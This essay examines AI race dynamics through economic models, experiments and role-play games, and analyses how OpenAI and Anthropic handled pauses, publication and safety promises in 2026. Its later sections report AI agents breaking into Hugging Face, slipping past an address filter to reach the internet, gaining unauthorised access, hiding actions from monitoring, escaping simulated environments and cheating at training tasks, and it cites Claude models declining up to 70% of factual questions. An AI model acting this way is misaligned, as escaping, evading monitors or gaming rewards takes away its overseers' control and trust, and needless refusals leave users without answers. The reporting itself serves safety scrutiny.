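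Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, modelled firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts them towards speed. Once the market passes a certain size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. This closely resembles the "really bad equilibrium" that Steven Adler described when he left OpenAI. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation helps in some circumstances, which gives some support to Aschenbrenner's idea of merging the labs, though a merger would also concentrate power.

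A longer lead doesn't always make a race safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models when a state would deploy a risky technology before learning how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard holds back unless it catches up with the leader. But according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of an earlier version, a larger gap raises the risk when hostility is high. A laggard that dreads losing the race has little to lose by deploying the technology before it is safe. Aschenbrenner and Amodei both want a long lead over a rival they regard as very hostile, which is when a long lead is dangerous in the model. Their plan works better if the rival is too far behind to have anything worth deploying.

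### When restraint is selfish

Roussel and colleagues allow a catastrophe to be worse than a rival's complete victory, which Armstrong's model does not. Their model has two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, and each chooses to race to superintelligence or to pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, while pausing is assumed to be completely safe. The model includes the size of the gap between the states, the uncertainty about whether superintelligence can be built, and the winner's advantage, which runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the winner takes all. It also includes the cost of losing control, which can be many times larger than the value of winning.

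Depending on these numbers, the states end up in one of four situations:

| Situation | What happens | When it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Safe harmony | Both pause, whatever the other does | Catastrophe is extremely costly |
| Trust | Each will pause if it believes the other will | Catastrophe is costly, but each side fears that the other will race |
| Subversion | The frontrunner pauses and the laggard races | The laggard sees a chance to overtake and fears catastrophe less |
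| Preemption | Both race | Fear of the rival outweighs fear of catastrophe, especially when the two are level |

When winning brings a smaller advantage, a catastrophe doesn't have to be as bad for a mutual pause to be stable. More uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible has the same effect, because neither side can be confident that a sprint would succeed. Winner-take-all belief therefore makes a pause harder to reach, but enough fear of catastrophe can outweigh it. In the earlier worked example, too, slowing alone would beat racing even at an L of 0 if a catastrophe were more than about three times as bad as winning is good.

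This is a useful reply to the claim that rational states must race, though it doesn't show that they won't. Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because experts and the public are growing more worried, but the people who would have to pause are a few officials and executives, who may not share those worries. The assumption that a pause removes all risk may also make pausing look better than it is, particularly if someone outside the agreement carries on.

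Fudenberg and Koh ask whether companies might slow down even if they had no concern for humanity. In their model, companies care only about profits, which a disaster would end permanently. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, and the risk begins when the more advanced company gets ahead of it. The companies race if the risk is low and match their pace to the progress of safety if it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can be stable, so two companies could be stuck in a race even though a slower pace would also have been stable.

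Such companies would tolerate an alarming level of risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that profits grow by 10% a year if both companies race and by 4% if both keep pace with safety. If they start level with each other and with safety, they do better by racing unless the risk of disaster averages more than about 6% a year. At 6% a year, the chance of a disaster within ten years is about 45%. Fudenberg and Koh note that companies that also cared about the harm to society would slow down more readily. Faster safety research helps too, but doesn't reliably end the race. Even when safety advances almost as fast as AI can, racing remains stable at some levels of risk.

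These models show what would follow if developers calculated correctly and held certain beliefs. They give good reason to expect that winner-take-all beliefs make developers less careful, but none of them measures how real developers behave.

### A race between paid volunteers

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested the idea on people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 340 completed the experiment. The participants were not AI engineers. Their average age was about 28, and 44% of those in the main analysis were South African.

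Participants played in pairs, each taking the role of a company in a race for "technological supremacy". In every round, each player chose either a safe move, which took them forward 1 step, or an unsafe move, which took them forward 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units of experimental money, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

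Players also earned a little in each round. If both were safe, they got 1 unit each, and if both were unsafe, they got 2 each. If only one was unsafe, that player got 2.4 and the other got 0.6.

A player who made unsafe moves and then won or tied the race risked a "setback", which wiped out everything they had earned in it. The probability of a setback was the share of the player's moves that were unsafe multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a 60% maximum, for example, a player who made unsafe moves half the time would face a 30% risk.

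The rules imply the following average earnings for a pair who always made the same kind of move. The last column shows how often participants chose the unsafe move from the second round onwards.

| Risk ceiling | Earnings each if both are always safe | Earnings each if both are always unsafe | Unsafe moves observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 56.4% |

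Under the 90% ceiling, two players who always made unsafe moves could expect less than an eighth of what two players who always made safe moves would get. Even so, more than half the moves in that group were unsafe.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play more safely under the 90% ceiling than under the 60% one, and general appetite for risk, measured with a choice between six gambles, to predict unsafe play. The data supported neither prediction. The difference between the 60% and 90% groups was close to zero.

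The prize may help explain why the ceiling mattered so little, since even a tiny lead wins all of it. Against an opponent who always plays safe, one unsafe move in nine rounds is enough to win by half a step. Under the 90% ceiling, that move still carries only a 10% risk of a setback, and it raises a player's expected earnings from 59 to about 99.

Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group after seeing the first results. This group played unsafe somewhat more often than the other two, a difference that was only just statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. People responded, but only weakly, to very large differences in risk.

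#### Responding to a rival

The more interesting results are exploratory, meaning that the researchers had not committed to testing for them. The main regression covered 338 participants and 2,888 decisions. Participants were more likely to play unsafe if their opponent had just done so, with a coefficient of about 0.6. An effect of that size would raise an even chance of playing unsafe to about 65%.

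The effect was smaller in the type of model that Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered. The coefficient was 0.28, which would raise an even chance to 57%, and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057). The direction was the same, so it is reasonable to think that people did respond to each other, but the size of the response is uncertain.

The evidence that falling behind made people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the simpler regressions, players who were ahead were if anything slightly more likely to play unsafe. In the fullest regression, being a step further ahead reduced unsafe play (coefficient −0.30, p = 0.048), but this estimate applies only when both players had just played safe. When a player had just played unsafe against a safe opponent, the same regression implies that being further ahead slightly increased unsafe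 play. Leaving out players' first-round choices also made the main estimate statistically insignificant (p = 0.11).

Even a solid link between opponents' moves would not prove that one caused the other, because each move depends on everything both players have done so far. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading the coefficients as causal effects. The measured factors also explained little of the variation in what people did. A simulation with four simple strategies reproduced the broad differences between the groups, but it fitted best when the simulated players behaved almost at random.

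A more basic limitation is that the experiment can't show how much of the unsafe play was due to competition. The prize for winning was the same in all three groups, and no group worked alone or shared the prize. All participants also read the same instructions about a race for supremacy, so the experiment can't show whether that description affected how they played.

Applying the results to AI labs requires further assumptions. The participants risked a few pounds of their own money and could harm nobody else. An engineer may have spent years thinking about the danger, works with colleagues who can object, and could help cause a disaster that harms other people. These differences might make engineers more careful than the participants, or less careful, since they would not suffer all the harm from a mistake themselves. The finding that people respond to what a rival does is the most likely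 to apply to labs, because economists have found similar behaviour in many repeated games.

### Role-playing the race

Simulation games are much richer than experiments in which people choose between two buttons, but they are weaker evidence. In *Intelligence Rising*, participants play the leaders of the United States, China and AI companies over several imagined years. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports what the game's three lead facilitators learned from 43 games, almost 200 hours of play, between September 2020 and July 2024.

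The companies usually ended up racing each other. Players running companies stressed safety when talking to governments but often gave it a low priority in private. Spying was common, and most games included the theft of a model or its algorithms. Companies tended to side with their own governments, and the losing bloc often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its most powerful AI. Agreements to slow down were possible, usually when governments imposed them, but players struggled to trust each other and often cheated.

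The games rarely produced a single winner. Several teams often reached the most powerful AI at the same time, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues call "winners take all rather than winner takes all". This is mild evidence against one developer getting far ahead of the others, though it may just reflect the games' rules.

The same problem affects the other patterns. The designers built the game around a race and intended it partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. Players who cut corners may have been acting out what they thought a technology executive would do. No comparison group played a version without a race, and the findings come from facilitators' recollections, collected by an independent interviewer, rather than from counts of what happened in each game.

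The facilitators' own change of mind is more unusual. They became more worried about a race, especially about a war over AI, and more accepting of the idea that China might "win", particularly if an agreement protected the independence of Western states. In the worked example's terms, they came to value L more. Such an agreement would raise L by making defeat less terrible, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model this would reduce the danger even if nobody became less competitive.

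### Does talk of a race change minds?

To separate the effect of race framing from the effect of an actual race, researchers need to give similar people different descriptions at random. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe did something close to this with members of the American public, for GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. All the respondents read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some read nothing more. The others also read one of three short news articles:

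- A nationalist article quoted a senior National Security Council official and argued that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China.
- An article on the risks of an arms race quoted Elon Musk and warned of a catastrophic war.
- An article on common humanity also warned of a catastrophic war, but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Respondents then said how much they agreed with two policies. One was to invest more in military AI so as not to fall behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was to work hard to cooperate with China, even if the United States had to give up some of its advantages.

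Only the article quoting Musk had much effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27%. The nationalist article did little to raise support for investment, and none of the articles changed support for cooperation much. Hawking's article had surprisingly little effect given that it described the same danger as Musk's, so the wording or the messenger may have mattered more than the argument.

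On average, people weakly agreed with both keeping up with China and cooperating with it, and their answers to the two questions were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.05). As the worked example would lead us to expect, they didn't see the two policies as opposites.

The experiment offers some reassurance that a single nationalist article has little effect, but it did not test race framing itself. Even the respondents who read no article had just read that an arms race was beginning. If that sentence made people more hawkish, it did so equally in all four groups, so comparing them could not reveal the effect. One short article is also a poor substitute for years of memos, essays and conversations with colleagues.

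More recent studies of the public have measured preferences instead of testing messages about a race. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in seven countries in which respondents compared proposed rules with different features. On average, they favoured safety over innovation and international rules over national ones. In Change Research's poll *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, most American voters said they would choose stricter rules even if China might take the lead. People can evidently hear about a race with China and still prefer caution, but these results don't show whether hearing about it made them less cautious.

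No published experiment seems to have randomly varied race framing among AI engineers or other technical staff. A single article might affect engineers less than the public because they know more about AI, or it might affect them more because many have shares in a company that would gain from winning. A nationalist message might also harden existing views more than it changes them, as Aiken and colleagues' survey suggested.

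A better experiment would separately vary whether engineers face a rival and whether their instructions describe a race. Researchers could ask engineers to prepare software for release, with a bonus for finishing quickly and optional safety tests that take time. Half would compete against another team for the bonus, and half would only have to beat a deadline. Within each half, some would read instructions describing a race and others would read neutral ones. The number of safety tests they ran would measure care without relying on self-reports.

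If engineers ran fewer tests whenever the instructions mentioned a race, even with no rival, the way executives talk to staff would itself be a safety problem. If engineers ran fewer tests only when they had a real rival, softening that talk would do little, and labs would have to change the competition between them.

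## What companies did about pausing, publishing and safety promises

No experiment has tested whether talk of a race makes engineers less careful, but the companies that employ them have often had to choose between speed and care. Those choices help show whether company leaders believe what they say. An executive who thinks second place is worthless is likely to be reluctant to pause alone, to publish anything a rival could use, or to make a promise that would put the company at a disadvantage to rivals that have not made it.

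### OpenAI's two pauses

Two discoveries led OpenAI to slow down in the summer of 2026. In July it learned that its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test. On 7 August it concluded that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might have reached "Critical", the highest level of cyberattack skill in its safety policy. It announced its response on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

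Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a restricted way to run code. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it made the announcement, as were many other jobs involving Astra. OpenAI was moving those jobs to more secure systems, starting with safety research.

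OpenAI had held back finished models before, such as GPT-2 in 2019, but had never announced a limit on training. Altman wrote on X that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards, but OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime". The company reported "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. Heath (2026), a technology journalist, thought investors would probably have reacted strongly if OpenAI had been a public company.

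Despite the pause, OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, and demand was so heavy that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 Pro plan, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

Nine days later, OpenAI had to stop again. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) explains that an agent in a training run was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but found a gap in the system that filters internet addresses and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI had argued in writing that the run was safe, assuming that the model could not reach the live internet. The company stopped the run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

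OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, so the wider pause lasted 11 days at most. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

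### Did competitors follow?

On 14 August, four days before OpenAI announced its first pause, Anthropic said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) presented this as a reversal of the companies' usual roles. Heath suggested that Anthropic's alignment work might be ahead, that its models might be less capable and so less troublesome, or that the company might have seen warning signs and not discussed them.

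Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, disclosed that the company had stopped reinforcement learning in its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Most of that training had resumed by then, so the pause was probably under way when Anthropic said that it didn't need one. That statement is compatible with the disclosure, because stopping training in some environments is a much smaller step than pausing a model. Anthropic was also responding to incidents involving its own models, so the pause is weak evidence that it followed OpenAI.

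Anthropic also revealed it had slowed down in the spring, before any of these incidents. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month because it was producing environments faster than it could check them. It flagged more than 10% of them for faults such as tasks that rewarded cheating. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features.

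| Company and date | What stopped | For how long | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Changes to training environments | About a month | Faulty environments were outpacing checks |
| OpenAI, summer 2026 | Reinforcement learning on the latest models for release | Two weeks | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's skill at cyberattacks |
| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Several weeks | Unauthorised actions by Claude in tests |
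| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | At most 11 days | An agent reached the internet |
| Anthropic, from November 2026 | The start of pretraining for the next model | At least six weeks | Security of the model's weights, and alignment |

Pretraining, in the last row, is the early stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Anthropic moved the start from November to January. Amodei described the delay as a precaution and not a response to a specific security incident, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026).

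Outsiders did not learn of the April freeze for more than four months. Rivals can't match a slowdown they don't know about, and other labs may have slowed down without announcing it. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that when Anthropic disclosed its summer pause, it was only the second leading lab to reveal one. To Nolan, the two companies now seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety while trying not to lose customers to a more capable model.

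### Can a lab stop alone?

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped important work without an agreement, so the claim that no lab can stop alone is literally false. But people who make the claim usually mean that a lab can't stop for long without falling behind, and none of these pauses tested that.

OpenAI's two training pauses lasted about 25 days in total. If its nearest rival were two months behind and carried on at full speed, stopping completely for 25 days would shrink OpenAI's lead by about 40%. OpenAI probably lost less than that, since the first pause covered only part of its training. Amodei hopes that pacing will gain an extra year or two, which is at least six times as long as a two-month lead.

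Someone with a strong winner-take-all belief can support a short pause. In the earlier worked example, racing is worth 40 to a developer who gives a rival's victory no value. If a brief pause halves the chance of catastrophe to 10%, pausing alone is better as long as the developer keeps more than about a 44% chance of winning if catastrophe is avoided, compared with 50% in a race. A pause of a few weeks might lower that chance by less than six percentage points, while a year would probably lower it by far more. So these pauses do not show that the executives who ordered them had stopped believing in a race.

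The pauses also addressed a risk that AI companies have unusually strong selfish reasons to avoid, because an AI that breaks into other organisations' systems exposes its developer to lawsuits, investigations and lost customers. Companies have much less selfish reason to pause over risks that fall mostly on other people.

OpenAI still argues that a lab holding back alone can lose ground. In an essay of 30 November, Altman and Brockman described their own pause as a competitive disadvantage. They proposed that all frontier labs accept limits on how far superintelligence can exceed people's abilities, and relax them as safety improves. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control of the future (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more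 capable AI* (2026) points out that they did not specify the first limit or what a lab must show before passing it.

Steven Adler, who said when he left OpenAI that the labs were stuck in a bad equilibrium, called the pauses a good first step. He told Nolan that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing", not "ad hoc decisions to slow down". His objection is reasonable because a company that pauses voluntarily can resume whenever it chooses, so its rivals have no reason to rely on the pause.

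President Trump's response to the September pause did not encourage such an agreement. He told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and was "leading China by a lot" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). In the same week, he had agreed with Xi Jinping to share information about AI dangers.

### How labs came to publish less

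Sutskever said in 2016 that OpenAI should become less open as AI advanced. OpenAI did so in March 2023, when it left the model's size, training data, computing power and training method out of its technical report on GPT-4. The report cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Sutskever told The Verge that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition, though he expected that to change. His statement is unusually clear evidence of motive, because a company gains little by admitting that it keeps secrets mainly to stay ahead.

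A company can want to stay ahead without holding a winner-take-all belief, as soft drink makers do when they protect their recipes. But OpenAI was withholding basic facts about its methods, and most researchers in the 2019 survey thought that at least a high-level description must always be shared.

Google took longer to restrict what its researchers published. In 2017 they published the transformer, the design behind most modern language models, and OpenAI built GPT on it. The Washington Post reported that in February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT came out, Jeff Dean told Google's researchers that they would share papers only after the company had turned the work into products. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing interviews with current and former researchers, reported that Google DeepMind had a stricter system, with a six-month delay for "strategic" papers on generative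 AI and several layers of approval.

Google had watched a rival use its published work to overtake it, at least for a time. That experience supports the claim that openness helps followers, which would worry even an ordinary company, but it also counts against the claim that a leader keeps its lead. A six-month publication delay suggests that the managers who chose it expected most of an idea's competitive value to fade in that time, which is hard to reconcile with a belief in a permanent advantage.

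OpenAI has recently moved a little the other way by publishing, with its November essay, how its models' perplexity had changed over time. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. OpenAI wants labs to use it, alongside other tests, to judge when a model has reached an agreed limit. Rivals can use these scores to see how fast OpenAI is advancing, but not to copy its methods. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such information makes a slowdown easier to sustain because companies can't quietly build a lead.

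### Sharing safety work with rivals

Labs have been more willing to share what they know about safety. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and published the results in August. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more likely than Claude to help with misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models often declined to answer factual questions when unsure, refusing up to 70% in some tests. OpenAI's own reasoning models answered more questions but made more mistakes.

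Weeks before Anthropic and OpenAI published safety evaluations of each other's models, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's general access to Claude. It told WIRED that OpenAI's technical staff had broken its terms of service, but that it would keep access open for safety evaluations. Anthropic therefore treated OpenAI as both a competitor and a safety partner. An engineer can also compete on capabilities while cooperating on safety, so a lab's secrecy about capabilities doesn't show that its staff would oppose sharing safety research.

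The labs also cooperate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Members benefit from learning about each other's attackers, whatever they think about AGI, so the agreement is weak evidence that they reject winner-take-all beliefs.

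On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. This prompted its rival Anthropic to search its own records, and it found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic reported them on 30 July.

In an experiment that used details from OpenAI, Anthropic then trained a model on 80 environments in which models had cheated, or could have, and placed it in simulations based partly on the Hugging Face break-in. This model tended to break out of its simulated environment and attack other systems. Anthropic's released models did not behave nearly as badly in the same simulations. Anthropic published the result, which gives competitors a reason to check their own training environments. Someone who believes the AI race is winner-take-all would have good reason to share such a result if they feared that a rival's AI might escape,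 although someone who wanted rivals to fail at any cost would have kept it secret.

### The dispute over open weights

In July 2026 companies argued publicly about releasing open weights, which are trained model parameters that anyone can download and run. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) describes a letter called *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Microsoft led the effort, and 235 companies signed, including Nvidia and Amazon. OpenAI joined later.

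The signers argued that closed models are not automatically safe, since they can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. They also said that concentrating advanced AI in a few companies would create a few points of failure, while open weights would let many researchers find flaws and develop safeguards. They defended distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, as a widely used and legitimate technique.

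Anthropic did not sign, and published its own position three days later. According to Willison, Amodei warned that autocracies might build stronger models than American companies, and that people might use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks. Amodei wanted a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. He also wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights, so the dispute was narrower than openness versus secrecy.

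Both sides appealed to American leadership in a contest mainly with China. As in the dispute over chip exports, they disagreed about whether leadership means supplying the world's technology or having the most powerful model first. A person who thinks the winner takes all will usually care more about the most powerful model, but a person with shares in Anthropic may prefer the same policy for financial reasons, because Anthropic sells access to closed models. Nvidia has a financial interest in open models because it sells chips to people who run them.

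It is hard to infer a company's position from what it signs. By 2 August, OpenAI had both signed the open-weights letter and endorsed the employee statement on pacing, although nobody can withdraw an open model that turns out to be dangerous. A defender could answer that the danger depends on the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) describes how OpenAI tested what an attacker could do with its gpt-oss models before releasing them in August 2025. Researchers trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at creating biological threats and at hacking. It still performed worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was itself below the "High" level of danger in both areas. However, it might have slightly increased the biological capabilities available from open models.

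That is good evidence about one model at one time. It also compares the new danger with dangers that other developers have already created, so the comparison becomes more permissive as those developers release stronger models.

### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI built the same comparison into its main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. When it revised the framework in April 2025, it announced that if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". To do so, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

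If OpenAI's safeguards rated 10 on an invented scale and a rival released an equally dangerous system with safeguards rated 4, OpenAI could lower its own to 5, provided it judged that this added little risk. If several labs adopted the same rule, the least careful developer would largely determine how far the others could lower their safeguards, although they would stay slightly above its level.

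The clause makes sense for some dangers, even to someone who doesn't believe in a race. If anyone can already get instructions for a weapon from a rival's model, refusing to give them protects few people. The clause makes much less sense for loss of control, because an uncontrollable AI is still dangerous when another company already has one. The requirement to announce any adjustment is valuable because it prevents OpenAI from quietly using a competitor as a reason to weaken its safeguards.

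In August 2026 OpenAI strengthened its safeguards, just after Anthropic had said that no pause was necessary. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also rewriting its framework. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the company's second pause, said developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally they would do this with a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument like those used in aviation, though OpenAI called this an aspiration. Its experience that month showed why such documents need outside scrutiny, since one false assumption about internet access had undermined its own.

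Anthropic's policy changed more. In its original Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, the company promised to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In version 3, adopted in February 2026, it separated what it would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. It argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

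This puts the worked example's argument against slowing down alone into a safety policy. Anthropic retained a promise to delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI had promised to stop competing when a careful rival was ahead. Neither promise clearly covers a race between two labs that are almost level. Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts that the pressure to cut safety is greatest in such a race if the labs know each other's capabilities.

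Critics can fairly say that Anthropic dropped its strongest promise when competition made it hard to keep. Anthropic can reply that a promise no company would keep does little good, and that it has since paused training and delayed a model though nothing required it to. But the November delay came when Anthropic was doing well commercially, so it is better evidence of how the company acts when it is ahead than of how it would act if it were behind.

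OpenAI has replaced its Charter's promise about rivals with a vaguer statement. In principles published in April 2026, OpenAI said it expects periods when it will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This could cover more situations than the Charter's promise did, but it has no specific trigger. In a later policy statement, OpenAI promised to build voluntary standards with other labs "with or without government support".

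### Letting evaluators in

Anthropic and OpenAI both brought in outside evaluators in late 2026. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR employees had much the same access as its own staff. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization works on an agreed range of questions and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

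Accepting embedded evaluators is a real concession from companies that compete by keeping secrets, but it gives up less than publishing does, because an evaluator can check a lab's claims without giving its methods to a rival. Someone who believes a small technical lead could be decisive can therefore support embedded evaluators, and probably should if they want a slowdown that each side can verify.

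OpenAI's agreements came a month after Anthropic's and two months after Amodei called on every company to admit evaluators. The timing fits Anthropic's hope that others will copy its safety practices, but OpenAI had already let METR and Redwood do a pilot review earlier in the year, and the summer's incidents gave both companies the same reason to seek outside help.

### Other reasons for the same conduct

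A few executives make most of these decisions, and their employees may disagree with them. We can learn little from OpenAI's pause about what a typical OpenAI engineer wanted, because even engineers who opposed it had to stop work.

Staff may still have influenced the decision. Several people who had led safety or ethics work at OpenAI had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if there had been no pause. An AI commentator known as Roon, widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, asked on X whether the pauses were a success for the July employee statement. They may have been, but the statement, the break-in and the warning about Astra all came within three weeks, so nobody outside the company can separate their effects.

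OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly both preparing for stock-market listings at around a trillion dollars each. A pause could alarm investors, but so could another break-in. In September Altman said the shift towards safety would have drawbacks but was worthwhile to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). Such confidence is valuable to a company about to sell shares. OpenAI was also short of computing power that month, so it had less to lose by running fewer experiments.

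The companies made some of their safety commitments to comply with the law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models regulated under the European Union's AI Act, while the company says its Preparedness Framework sometimes goes beyond legal requirements. Only the commitments that the law doesn't require are useful evidence of what its leaders believe. Antitrust law can also limit cooperation between companies, and Anthropic asked for a pacing mechanism that was "lawful" as well as verifiable.

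Anthropic's freeze in April is the hardest of these acts to explain as publicity, because the company didn't announce it until the end of August. But the freeze also had a commercial benefit, since customers have little use for a model that has learned to cheat at its tasks.
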